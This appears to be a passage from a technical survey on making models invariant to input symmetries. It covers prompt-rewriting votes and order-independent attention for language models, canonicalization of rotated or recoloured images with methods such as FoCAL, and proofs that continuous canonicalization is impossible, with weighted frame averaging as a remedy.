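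The height problem gave the largest gain, from 79% to 99%. Its rewritings reorder the ten comparisons and switch their phrasing between "taller" and "shorter", giving about 3.7 billion versions. The size of the gain depends partly on the starting point, because each baseline prompt is a random version from the orbit. When the rewritings only reordered the comparisons, repeated sampling reached 94% and rewriting reached 100%. On the harder question of who holds a particular rank among the 11, such as the fourth tallest, the model was right about a third of the time with either method.

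Multiple-choice questions need an extra step because the correct letter changes when the options are reordered. If the right answer, "oxygen", is option B in one order and option D in another, a model that is right both times answers B and then D. Each letter therefore has to be converted to the option it stands for before the votes are counted. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.6% with votes over 16 orders aligned in this way. Without alignment it scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

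A single run in the original order scored 91.8%, and a vote over three such runs scored 92.2%. The study has only three runs per order, which isn't enough to compare 16 orders with 16 runs of one order.

### When most of the orbit is wrong

All three significant losses came from cycle detection on graphs with 8 nodes, each with a different model. When a graph has no cycle, the models still tend to answer "yes", however one numbers the nodes. With random sampling off, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" for 48% of these graphs in their starting version and for 62% of the versions across the orbit.

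As with the fluid model, averaging can't remove a bias that the whole orbit shares, and voting can increase the error. If each of 15 independent runs is wrong with probability 0.62, the majority is wrong with probability 0.83. This affects any vote, so repeated sampling also did worse than a single run on this task. Rewriting did slightly worse than repeated sampling because its result more reliably matched the orbit's majority answer.

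Rewriting is therefore worthwhile only when a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A deployer can check this by trying the method on a few hundred questions with known answers, but can't determine it from theory or from how often the answers change. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 90% of the 24-node graphs in the node-degree task, and rewriting still didn't help.

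Another experiment suggests that such sensitivity comes partly from training. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a tiny network to count edges using a single standard format. It was 100% accurate in that format and 85% accurate on random rewritings, and averaging over 16 rewritings raised the latter to 99.5%. Training on randomly rewritten examples made the network invariant, so averaging no longer helped. If a deployer knows the training format and can convert inputs to it, one run in that format takes less compute than averaging over 16 rewritings.

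### Paraphrases as inexact symmetries

Most questions in ordinary prose have no known group of exact rewritings. A language model can paraphrase them, but a paraphrase may lose or change information, and no operation reliably undoes it. Averaging over paraphrases therefore doesn't guarantee invariance, because there is no orbit to average over.

To measure how often rewording loses meaning, Tahmasebi and Weber had Phi-4-mini reword descriptions of graphs, then used a second call to extract the list of edges from each rewording. The extracted list differed from the true one for 12% of the rewordings at 12 nodes and 33% at 24 nodes, though the extractor may have caused some of these mismatches. After discarding the mismatched rewordings, voting over 16 rewordings beat repeated sampling by 9.8 points on edge counting at 12 nodes. At 24 nodes, the average over the rewordings reached 87%, compared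 with 100% for exact rewritings of the same graphs. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased for itself, many rewordings were near duplicates and edge counting hardly improved.

This filter requires the true list of edges, which nobody has for an ordinary question. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested paraphrasing without it. They used Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. The model wrote several paraphrases in one call, answered each separately, and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points over a single run, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.7. Sampling the original question repeatedly raised it by 0.9 points, and adding random typos raised it by about 1.2. For each method, they used the number of copies (2, 4 or 6) that had worked best on separate questions.

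Greater variety in the answers didn't improve accuracy. The answers disagreed on 37.8% of questions when the copies contained typos, compared with 27.4% when they were paraphrases and 22.8% when the same question was sampled repeatedly. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps only if the copies keep the question's meaning, since a damaged question mostly adds wrong answers. Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga averaged a model's scores over its own paraphrases of factual questions and similarly found that the quality of the paraphrases mattered more than their number or diversity.

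Paraphrasing's advantage over repeated sampling also doesn't last as well as the two-model proof might suggest. On a set of mathematics problems, paraphrasing peaked at five copies, while repeated sampling kept improving and had nearly caught up by ten. In edge counting, by contrast, repeated sampling stalled well below paraphrasing.

### Removing order from the input

If the only unwanted variation is the order of some items, one can hide that order from the model instead of averaging over it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gets order from the position number of each token (a word or part of a word) and from an attention mask, which usually lets a token draw information only from earlier tokens. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents Set-Based Prompting, a method that changes the position numbers and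 the mask but not the model's parameters.

For a multiple-choice question, the method treats the options as parallel branches:

- Every option starts at the same position number, directly after the question.
- Tokens in an option can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of that option, but not on the other options.
- Text after the options can draw on all of them.

Attention adds up weighted contributions from the visible tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Nothing else in the modified input shows which option came first, so every order gives the same output. This method gives exact invariance in one run, whereas averaging over all orders of ten options would take 3.6 million runs. But the options can't be labeled with letters or numbers, because the labels would show their order.

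McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On a common-sense quiz, a modified model's accuracy was usually above the share of questions the unmodified model got right in both of two opposite option orders, and below the share it got right in at least one. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, they compared some modified models with the unmodified versions across all 24 orders of the options. The modified Llama 2 models did about as well as the unmodified ones did in a typical order, or better, but modified Llama 3 only matched the unmodified model's worst order. The likely drawbacks are that the model can no longer use one option to help interpret another and that it never saw such inputs in training.

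Training can reduce the second drawback. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) fine-tunes models on inputs in this form and reports significantly better accuracy. *Set-LLM* (2025) also changes the mask and the positions, and its models beat the strongest alternative on all four of its benchmarks in a single run.

Liu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they applied eight remedies to the same 1.7-billion-parameter decision model. Their version of the branching idea is tree attention. The table shows averages over seven datasets for some of the methods. The loss is average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every tested order.

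| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Loss in worst order (points) | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1× |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8× |
| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 68.5 | 0 | 14–32× |
| Options encoded without seeing the question | 60.5 | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention added at inference | 66.8 | 0 | 1× |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9 | 0 | 1× |

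Adding tree attention to the finished model lowers average accuracy by 1.1 points and raises worst-case accuracy by 9.3 points, from 57.5% to 66.8%. That seems worthwhile for software that acts on every decision. Averaging over a few random orders is better when average accuracy matters most, or when the model is available only through an interface that doesn't expose its attention mask.

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate the model's preference for each position and subtract it, but this raised the loss from 10.4 to 12.5 points. The model apparently has no consistent preference, such as favouring the first option, that one correction could remove from every question. Training on shuffled options reduced the loss by less than one point.

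Sorting the options alphabetically is an even simpler way to get exact invariance. This form of canonicalization gives the model the same input whatever order the user chose. But the answers can still depend on the designer's arbitrary choice of sort order. *Prism-1* (2026) shows that sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of another's, with no difference in accuracy.

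### Evidence from stronger models

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in December 2026. Tahmasebi and Weber used only small open models. The experiments with changed attention masks also used open models, because outsiders can't alter a closed model's internals. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's current Decisions API, but only for sensitivity to order, not with tree attention.

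The best evidence on a large closed model comes from Kozodoi and colleagues, who also ran the bigger Claude 4.5 models on a multilingual exam benchmark. Paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.0 for Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. The gain for Opus amounts to one of the 400 questions. They attribute the smaller gains to the stronger models being close to their ceiling. But Opus still got almost 12% of the questions wrong, so it may be making the same errors in every wording, which voting can't correct.

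Other studies measured the sensitivity of large models without trying to remove it. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) shuffled the option letters in questions about photographs for three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, though accuracy on single tasks changed by up to 6.9. Accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added irrelevant statements to problems for GPT-5-mini, 14.8% of the answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so total accuracy hardly changed.

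Reasoning at length may reduce the effect of order, but the evidence is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of reasoning models varied less with the position of the relevant document in the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that asking four small open models to explain their reasoning strengthened each model's preference for one position, and also reversed which position one of the models preferred.

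In larger models, the phrasing of a logic problem's premises seems to affect accuracy more than their order. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting them with converse phrasing, such as "behind" for "in front of", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. This rewriting closely resembles the switch between "taller" and "shorter" that Tahmasebi and Weber successfully averaged over in a 7-billion-parameter model. Their procedure needs only ordinary access to GPT-5, so it would be easy to test whether it recovers the lost accuracy.

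## Turning an image to a typical view before classifying it

Averaging predictions over versions of an input fails when the model is wrong on most of them, which often happens with rotated photographs. Most photographs on the internet are upright, so a classifier trained on them may recognise a dog in the upright copy but miss it in the copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Canonicalization avoids the misclassified copies by running the classifier on only one version of the image, usually the one with the lowest energy.

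### Why the lowest energy gives invariance

Let G be a group of transformations, x an image, and E any function that assigns a number to an image. The method computes E(tx) for every t in G and keeps the transformed image x* with the lowest value. Assume that no other transformed image has the same value as x*.

If the input is instead hx, a transformed copy of x, the candidates are the images thx. As t runs through the group, th also runs through every member exactly once, so these are the same images as before in a different order. The lowest-energy image is still x*, so the classifier returns f(x*) for both inputs. For example, if the four quarter-turns of a photograph have energies 7, 2, 5 and 6, starting from the third gives 5, 6, 7 and 2, and the image with energy 2 is chosen either way.

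The proof uses no property of E or f, so it works for any classifier. The result comes from *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, 2022). It extends to a segmenter when its mask is turned back afterwards. If t* takes x to x*, the final mask is t*⁻¹f(x*). The transformation t*h⁻¹ takes hx to x*, so undoing it gives ht*⁻¹f(x*), which is the first mask transformed by h. Several different turns take a plus sign to the same x*. They all give the same label, but a segmenter needs a rule for choosing which turn to undo.

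Both assumptions matter. If two different images tie for the lowest energy, the choice can depend on the starting copy. Rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form a group. With these rotations, an upright photograph has candidates from −30 to 30 degrees, while a copy turned by 20 degrees has candidates from −10 to 50, so the best image in one range may be missing from the other.

The proof also doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. Suppose E is the brightness of an image's top edge. Choosing the orientation with the lowest E gives exact invariance, but it turns many landscapes upside down because the sky is bright. The classifier then makes the same mistake whichever way up the photograph arrives.

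### Training a network to choose the view

Kaba and colleagues train a small network to choose the transformation. The network is equivariant, so turning the input by 90 degrees changes its choice by 90 degrees, and the original and turned images end up in the same orientation. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) found in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* that this works poorly with a pretrained classifier if the network is trained only to reduce the classifier's error. On CIFAR-10, the trained network turned the upright test photographs to angles spread evenly around the full circle. The classifier then had to classify images in every orientation, which canonicalization is meant to prevent.

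To fix this, they penalize the network for turning training images. The network assigns a probability to each of eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of no rotation. The penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.11 as that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Because the network is equivariant, learning not to turn upright images also teaches it to turn rotated images upright.

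The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

| Method | Upright images | Average over eight rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with small rotations only | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning with rotations by any angle | 80.2 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuning with the same eight rotations | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Canonicalizer of Kaba and colleagues | 78.5 | 77.5 |
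| Canonicalizer of Mondal and colleagues | 83.4 | 82.1 |

The penalty helps, but the advantage on rotated images is only 2.4 points in the fairest comparison, which is with augmentation by the same eight rotations. Both canonicalizers also required fine-tuning the classifier.

Mondal and colleagues tested segmentation on images rotated by quarter-turns, leaving the main model unchanged. Mask R-CNN, a standard segmenter, had a precision score of 45.6 out of 100 on upright images and 27.7 on average over the four orientations. With a canonicalizer of 0.2 million parameters, it scored 35.8 on both, so it had become invariant but lost almost 10 points on upright images, the kind it would normally receive. A canonicalizer with 1.9 million parameters raised both scores to 44.5 because it recognised the upright position more reliably. For the much larger Segment Anything Model (SAM), the larger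 canonicalizer raised the average over the four orientations from 58.8 to 62.1, lowered the upright score by only 0.2 points, and added 7.3% to the running time.

### Borrowing a sense of the typical from large models

A trained canonicalizer suits one dataset and one kind of transformation. Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCAL, avoids this training by taking its energy function from large models already trained on internet images. FoCAL generates many versions of the input, ranks them by energy, and passes the best to the classifier or segmenter.

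One part of the energy comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. FoCAL scores each version against a list of class names and computes

E_CLIP = α · (mean score) − β · (highest score),

usually with α = 1 and β = 0.5. If two versions both have a mean score of 0.10, but their highest scores are 0.30 and 0.20, their energies are −0.05 and 0. The first wins because it matches one class more clearly.

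The other part comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise. FoCAL adds random noise to the image, has the generator predict that noise, and uses the mean squared error of the prediction as the energy. The error tends to be lower for images like those in the generator's training data. In a test of finding the right orientation, CLIP alone succeeded for 68.9% of images, Stable Diffusion alone for 82.7%, and a weighted sum of the two energies for 89.5%. Most of the classification experiments still used only CLIP, to save computation.

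With eight rotations, FoCAL can score every version. Colour shifts vary continuously in two dimensions, so FoCAL searches them with Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the energies measured so far and uses it to estimate the energy and the uncertainty at untested settings. It then tests the setting with the largest expected improvement and updates the model. Singhal and colleagues typically found a good version within 50 to 100 evaluations. The search can still miss the lowest-energy version, in which case the proof of invariance no longer applies.

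For the chosen version to help accuracy, three assumptions must hold:

- At least one version looks like the images the classifier knows.
- The energy is lower for such versions than for unfamiliar ones.
- The classifier is most accurate on familiar images.

The second seems the most fragile outside ordinary photography. A model trained on internet images may have little basis for ranking microscope slides, for instance. FoCAL also uses some labelled data, because Singhal and colleagues tuned the energy function's weights for accuracy on small training or validation sets.

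### How much the energy function contributes

Singhal and colleagues tested FoCAL on 3D viewpoints using nearly 15,000 digital objects. They ranked views of each object by the probability a version of CLIP gave the correct label. From each starting view, a generator called TRELLIS built a 3D model of the object and rendered it from 60 directions. On the lowest-ranked starting views, FoCAL raised accuracy from 12% to 62%.

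Most of that gain doesn't depend on the energy function. The worst view was chosen because the classifier does badly on it, so almost any other view is likely to be better. For these starting views, a view picked at random from the 60 reached 56.2%, compared with 61.6% for the lowest-energy view. Ranking views by energy matters more over all starting views, where the lowest-energy view reached 79.5% and a random one 67.8%.

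A test on frames from real videos has the same problem. Singhal and colleagues chose frames for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3. FoCAL raised accuracy on these frames from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating each frame by a random angle raised it to 38.8%, and always using the same view of the TRELLIS model raised it to 45.9%.

FoCAL raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average over a range of colour shifts in lighting, and by nearly 15 points for large shifts. For changes in contrast, it raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average and by nearly 12 for large changes. The chosen image has typical colours, which may not be the true ones. On a benchmark for estimating the exact colour of the light, FoCAL's median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a specialised method.

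On CIFAR-10 images turned by random multiples of 45 degrees, CLIP scored 65.4% by itself, 82.8% with test-time augmentation, which averages over rotated copies, and 93.7% with FoCAL. Averaging should do badly here because most of the copies are in orientations that CLIP handles poorly. With 3D views, where many viewing directions are good, averaging comes closer to FoCAL.

The advantage over retraining is much less clear. In a small experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on rotated images. Training with rotated copies gave 72% accuracy, FoCAL gave 72.1%, and the two together gave 73.2%. FoCAL therefore only matched augmentation here, and it needed more computation for every image.

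FoCAL scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than the trained canonicalizers of Mondal and colleagues on rotated images from three small datasets, using classifiers that Mondal and colleagues had fine-tuned. The gap was wider on rotated images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where FoCAL scored 71.2% with a vision transformer (ViT) and the best trained canonicalizer scored 60.5%. That canonicalizer had been trained on another dataset, so the result shows that it transfers poorly but is little evidence of how well one trained on ImageNet would do.

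### Scoring a view with the classifier itself

*Tilt your Head* (Schmidt and Stober, 2024) needs no outside model because it computes the energy from the classifier's own class scores, or logits. Its basic energy is −log Σ exp(score), summed over the classes, which is low when at least one class has a high score. Its method, Inverse Transformation Search, first tries 17 rotations and keeps a few of the best. It keeps at most one for each predicted label, so that a later step can change the first guess. It then tries different scalings of the kept rotations, and then different amounts of shear.

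The classifier's confidence can be misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, confidence rose again for images turned by 90 degrees, apparently because these images strongly activated the network's detectors of horizontal edges. Schmidt and Stober reduce this effect by averaging the energy over runs with random parts of the network switched off and smoothing it over neighbouring transformations. They also use the curvature of the result as the score instead of its height, which penalises values at the edges of the search range.

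On images with random rotation, scaling and shear, the method raised accuracy from 50.2% to 88.9% on handwritten digits (excluding 9, which looks like a 6 after a half-turn) and from 32.0% to 66.4% on traffic signs. For rotation alone, a network with built-in rotational symmetry was still more accurate at most angles. Letting the search shift the image also made results worse on photographs of objects against new backgrounds, because the search sometimes centred the wrong object.

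Lindner and colleagues treat the choice of energy as a problem already studied in out-of-distribution detection. Detectors score how unlike the training data an input is, usually so that a system can reject it, but any such score can also rank the versions of an image. They compared about twenty scores and nine search methods on handwritten characters, sketches and 3D point clouds. The best score varied with the dataset but always measured distance. Such scores measure the distance from an image's internal features either to the nearest stored features of training images or to the average features of a class.

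A likely reason is that logits measure support for a class, and networks can assign very high confidence to images unlike any in their training data. Distance-based scores compare an image directly with known examples. One experiment fits this explanation. When Lindner and colleagues removed the limits on how far the search could scale or shear an image, accuracy fell. With a larger search budget, the drop became small for a distance score but remained large for logit energy. Logit energy probably doesn't rise reliably as distortions become extreme.

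On SI-Score, a benchmark of ImageNet objects rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds, whether canonicalization beat averaging depended on the score used to choose a rotation. ResNet-50 scored 48.0% by itself and 54.9% when averaging over 16 rotations. Choosing among 17 rotations by logit energy gave 48.3%, while choosing by nearest-neighbour distance gave 60.7%. For a vision transformer, Inverse Transformation Search scored 49.0% and averaging scored 49.5%.

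However, the nearest-neighbour score needs examples from the training data. For SI-Score, Lindner and colleagues set aside about 86,000 ImageNet images for this. Someone with only the finished model can't use this score, which removes one of the main attractions of working at inference time.

The best general method for searching continuous transformations was also one of the simplest. It tries random transformations and then improves the best few by gradient descent, within a budget equivalent to 60 runs of the classifier. Some methods that adjust one parameter at a time found lower energies than random search but often gave lower accuracy. Similarly, settings that made a score good at detecting unfamiliar images were not necessarily good for canonicalization, which requires the lowest score within each orbit to fall on a version that the classifier gets right.

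Retraining was still far more accurate where it was possible. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the best canonicalizer reached 56.1% on transformed images, while a classifier trained on transformed copies reached 82.1%. Letters that look alike after rotation can't explain this gap, since they affect both methods.

### The price on upright images and how a gate reduces it

Canonicalizing every image turns some upright photographs sideways. Singhal and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the rotated images were turned by random multiples of 45 degrees.

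| Classifier | Upright, plain | Upright, FoCAL | Rotated, plain | Rotated, FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

With FoCAL, ResNet-50 loses 8.9 points of accuracy on upright images and gains 13.4 on rotated ones, so its overall accuracy improves only if more than about 40% of incoming images are randomly rotated. The threshold is about 35% for the vision transformer and 22% for CLIP. Ordinary photo collections are unlikely to contain that many rotated images, though collections of satellite or microscope images might.

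Lindner and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy with a gate that canonicalizes an image only if its out-of-distribution score exceeds a threshold. A second gate keeps the result only if it scores lower than the original. Without the gates, their method scored 64.4% on upright EMNIST characters, compared with 83.2% for the classifier trained on transformed copies. The gated version kept most of the unmodified classifier's accuracy on upright images and most of the gain on transformed ones. The balance depends on the threshold, and Lindner and colleagues plot it as a curve because they had no dataset with a realistic mixture of upright and transformed images. The trade-off was less favourable on sketches, and results on SI-Score may overstate the gate's benefit because the dataset's artificial backgrounds make images easy to flag as out-of-distribution.

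Singhal and colleagues tried a simpler check that compares the input's energy with the energies of two copies rotated by 90 degrees in either direction. It distinguished upright images from others with 95% accuracy. If a check like this wrongly sent 5% of upright ImageNet photographs to FoCAL, ResNet-50 would lose at most 5 points on upright images, instead of 8.9. The loss would be about 0.4 points if those photographs were no harder than the rest, but they are probably the ones with misleading energies, so the true figure would lie between 0.4 and 5.

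The first gate also makes the invariance inexact. An upright photograph and a copy turned by 10 degrees may both fall below the threshold, so the classifier receives two different images. This is a good trade for most uses, since a small rotation rarely changes the answer and the upright images matter more.

A gate can also choose between two classifiers. On EMNIST, Lindner and colleagues used the score to send familiar images to the ordinary classifier and unfamiliar ones to a classifier trained on transformed images. This worked better than gated canonicalization with a learned energy function, so it is probably the better option for anyone who can train a second model.

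### Computation, scope and missing information

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many versions of the image the method scores and which energy function it uses. Singhal and colleagues report these figures for FoCAL without having optimised the code for speed.

| Change to undo | Versions scored | Computation relative to one plain run | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CLIP energy only | 8 | 8× | 0.5 |
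| Contrast | 12 | 12× | 1.2 |
| Colour | 35 | 35× | 5.2 |
| Rotation for segmentation, both energies | 4 | 58× | 0.9 |
| 3D viewpoint | 61 | not reported | 13.3 |

With only the CLIP energy, FoCAL needs no more computation than averaging over the same number of versions. The diffusion energy takes much more because the generator has to run several times on each version. Scoring the versions in parallel shortens the wait for rotations but doesn't reduce the total computation. Bayesian optimisation gains less from this because each choice depends on earlier results. Once trained, the canonicalizer for SAM needs far less computation, adding 7.3% to the running time.

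The deployer also has to specify the transformation. FoCAL can turn a photograph or correct its colours, but it can't determine which of these a given image needs, and Singhal and colleagues leave that problem open. Searching over every transformation at once is risky. Lindner and colleagues found that a wide search range wastes evaluations and includes distorted versions with misleadingly low scores. On handwritten digits, they got better results when they searched a range of scaling and shear too small to undo every distortion exactly.

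Two recent projects try to relax this requirement. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2026) learns the range of poses for each input without labels, because real symmetries differ between images and rarely match a group fixed in advance. It also provides a canonicalization layer to use at test time. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) presents a method that learns from examples how a transformation changes a network's internal features. Dinh and Deny trained on digits turned by up to 72 degrees, and accuracy stayed nearly constant across all 360 degrees. Their method requires training a new network, and they have shown it only on simple images of digits.

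Some changes also destroy information, so no search can undo them. Even rotating a square photograph cuts off its corners. When Singhal and colleagues turned ImageNet photographs back by exactly the right angle, ResNet-50 still scored 70.8% instead of 73.3%.

A change of viewpoint loses much more information. If a photograph shows a mug from the side opposite its handle, TRELLIS has to fill in the hidden side and may produce a cup without a handle. A photograph from the other side would lead to a different 3D model and a different set of candidate views. The proof of invariance fails because the two photographs no longer share an orbit. FoCAL can still help when the reconstruction is good, as its results on difficult views show, but a typical-looking view of an inaccurate reconstruction may mislead the classifier.

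A robot could avoid the guess by moving its camera. Singhal and colleagues tried this in virtual scenes, searching over the camera's position and direction for the view with the lowest energy. The searches often ended at views of prominent objects from normal angles, but some failed, and each took about four minutes.

### An attacker who targets the choice of view

Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker. Exact invariance would stop an attacker who can only rotate the image. But if the search over angles is limited, such an attacker could still look for a starting angle that leads the search to a bad view.

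Small pixel perturbations are a more serious threat because they change the orbit. An attacker could look for a perturbation δ that gives a sideways version of x + δ a lower energy than the upright one, so that the method turns a normal photograph on its side. Based on the ImageNet figures, ResNet-50's accuracy is roughly 45% on photographs that are not upright, compared with 73.3% on upright ones, so this could cause many errors even without an attack on the classifier. The attack doesn't require the energy to vary smoothly. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that FoCAL's chosen view isn't guaranteed to change continuously with the image. A tiny perturbation may therefore be enough to change the chosen view when two views have similar energies.

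Such an attack looks practical because CLIP and Stable Diffusion are public neural networks, so the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the energies. Using both models makes the attack harder, since the perturbation has to shift their weighted sum, but the attacker can optimise that sum directly. If there is a gate, the attacker could also lower a rotated image's out-of-distribution score so that the image passes through uncorrected.

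A standard attack on the classifier could miss all of this, because picking the lowest of eight energies is a discrete step with no useful gradient. A fair test would choose a wrong view in advance, then search for a single perturbation that makes the method select that view and the classifier fail on it.

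## Why choosing a single orientation can make predictions jump

Canonicalization can turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in what the model receives. For example, the input could be a pair of points in the plane, a and b, which the method rotates about the origin until a lies on the positive horizontal axis.

Suppose b is at (0, 1) and a is at (δ, 0), for a small positive δ. Point a is already on the positive axis, so the model receives b at (0, 1). If a moves to (−δ, 0), the method needs a half-turn to bring it back to the positive axis, and this takes b to (0, −1). Point a moved by only 2δ, which can be as small as we like, but b's canonical position moved by 2.

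Suppose the model returns the height of the second point. This function is smooth, and without canonicalization it gives 1 for both pairs. With canonicalization, it gives 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The combined model is exactly invariant to rotation, but its output jumps when a crosses the origin.

Changing the rule moves the jump but doesn't remove it. For example, rotating whichever point is farther from the origin onto the axis avoids the jump near the origin, but creates one where the two points are equally far from it. If b is at (0, 1) and a moves from (1.001, 0) to (0.999, 0), b becomes the farther point. The method then rotates b onto the axis, which sends a to (0, −0.999).

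### Which groups have no continuous choice

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for several common groups every rule has a jump. Their results concern n numbered points in d dimensions, such as the atoms of a molecule:

- For rotations, no continuous canonicalization exists if d is at least 2 and n is at least d.
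- For rotations combined with reflections, none exists if n is greater than d.
- For reorderings of the points, none exists if n and d are both at least 2.

The proof for rotations uses algebraic topology, but for two points a and b in the plane, the idea can be explained by counting turns. Suppose a continuous rule exists, and let the angle from a to b run once around the circle. If b is very close to the origin, all these inputs are nearly the same up to rotation, so the rule must place a in nearly the same direction each time, and a makes no full turn. If a is very close to the origin, the rule must instead hold b nearly still, so a has to make one full turn to produce all the angles. As a gradually shrinks and b lengthens, the number of turns has to change from 0 to 1, but a whole number can't change gradually, so the rule must jump somewhere. Dym and colleagues extend the result to higher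 dimensions by showing that a continuous rule in d dimensions would provide one in d − 1.

A second theorem covers finite groups, and its argument also applies to quarter-turns of photographs. If a photograph fades gradually into a copy of itself turned by 90 degrees, the first and last images belong to the same orbit, so the method must turn them by different amounts to reach the same canonical version. Because only four turns are available, the chosen turn must switch abruptly somewhere in the fade. Unless the original photograph looks the same after a half-turn, the four turned copies of every image in the fade are different, so the switch makes the canonical version jump. For a method that minimises an energy, such as FoCAL, the jump happens where two turns tie for the lowest energy.

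These theorems rule out a canonicalization that keeps every continuous model continuous. If the canonical version jumps from one point cloud to another, some continuous model outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A particular model may still give the same output on both sides of the jump, and the inputs that occur in practice may stay away from the jumps. For example, rotating a onto the axis is continuous as long as a never reaches the origin.

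Some symmetries allow a continuous choice. Moving the first point to the origin removes shifts, and sorting a list of single numbers removes its order. Sorting works because two numbers on a line can't swap places without being equal at some moment. In the plane, two points can swap places without meeting, so any rule for ordering them must switch their order somewhere along the way.

### Averaging over a few poses

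A natural remedy is to average over several poses, that is, several of the orientations or orderings a method could choose. Frame averaging does this with a small set of poses F(x) that depends on the input x:

(1/|F(x)|) Σ f(g⁻¹x), summed over every g in F(x).

The set of poses, called a frame, has to turn with the input, so that F(hx) = hF(x). The model then receives the same versions for every member of the orbit, so the average is exactly invariant. A frame with one pose is a canonicalization, and a frame containing the whole group gives group averaging. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, prove that averaging over any frame is equivalent to averaging over a set of canonical versions. When an input is symmetric, several poses in the frame produce the same version, so running the model once on each distinct version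 saves computation.

For the two points, one frame contains two poses, one with a on the positive axis and one with b on it. In the second pose, b's height is always 0. With a at (δ, 0), b's average height is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and with a at (−δ, 0), it is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. The jump shrinks from 2 to 1 but remains however small δ is.

Other frames have this problem too. Dym and colleagues prove that for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, the only frame that always preserves continuity is the whole group. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite number of poses is enough to preserve continuity. The turn-counting argument still applies, because with N poses the total number of turns would have to change gradually from 0 to N.

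### Weights that vanish before the jump

The frame above fails because the pose that depends on *a* keeps half the weight even when *a* is so close to the origin that a small shift can greatly change its direction. In a weighted frame, each pose's weight can depend on the input and fall to zero as the pose becomes ambiguous.

In the example, one can weight each pose by its point's distance from the origin, divided by the sum of both distances. When a is at (δ, 0) or (−δ, 0), the first pose has weight δ/(1 + δ), so the averaged height is δ/(1 + δ) or −δ/(1 + δ), respectively. For δ = 0.01, these heights are about 0.0099 and −0.0099. Both approach 0 as δ shrinks, so the averaged height no longer jumps.

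For reorderings, Dym and colleagues sort the points along several fixed directions and take a weighted average of the model's outputs. Each direction's weight is proportional to the smallest gap between neighbouring points along it, so the weight reaches zero just before two points swap places. The table gives the number of poses that continuity requires in the worst case, with figures for 20 points in brackets.

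| Symmetry of n points | Unweighted frame | Weighted frame |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1 | 1 |
| Reorderings in three dimensions, no two points equal | n! (about 2 × 10¹⁸) | at most 2n (40) |
| Rotations in the plane | infinitely many | at most n (20) |
| Rotations in three dimensions | infinitely many (conjectured) | at most n(n − 1) (380) |

Weighting makes continuity practical for small inputs, but it still takes 380 runs per molecule, whereas canonicalization takes one. If points may coincide, the number of poses in the construction for reorderings in three dimensions grows roughly as n⁴. Outputs that should rotate with the input, such as forces, cause another problem at symmetric inputs. Fixing it requires either a suitably restricted model or more poses, twice as many in the plane and four times as many in three dimensions.

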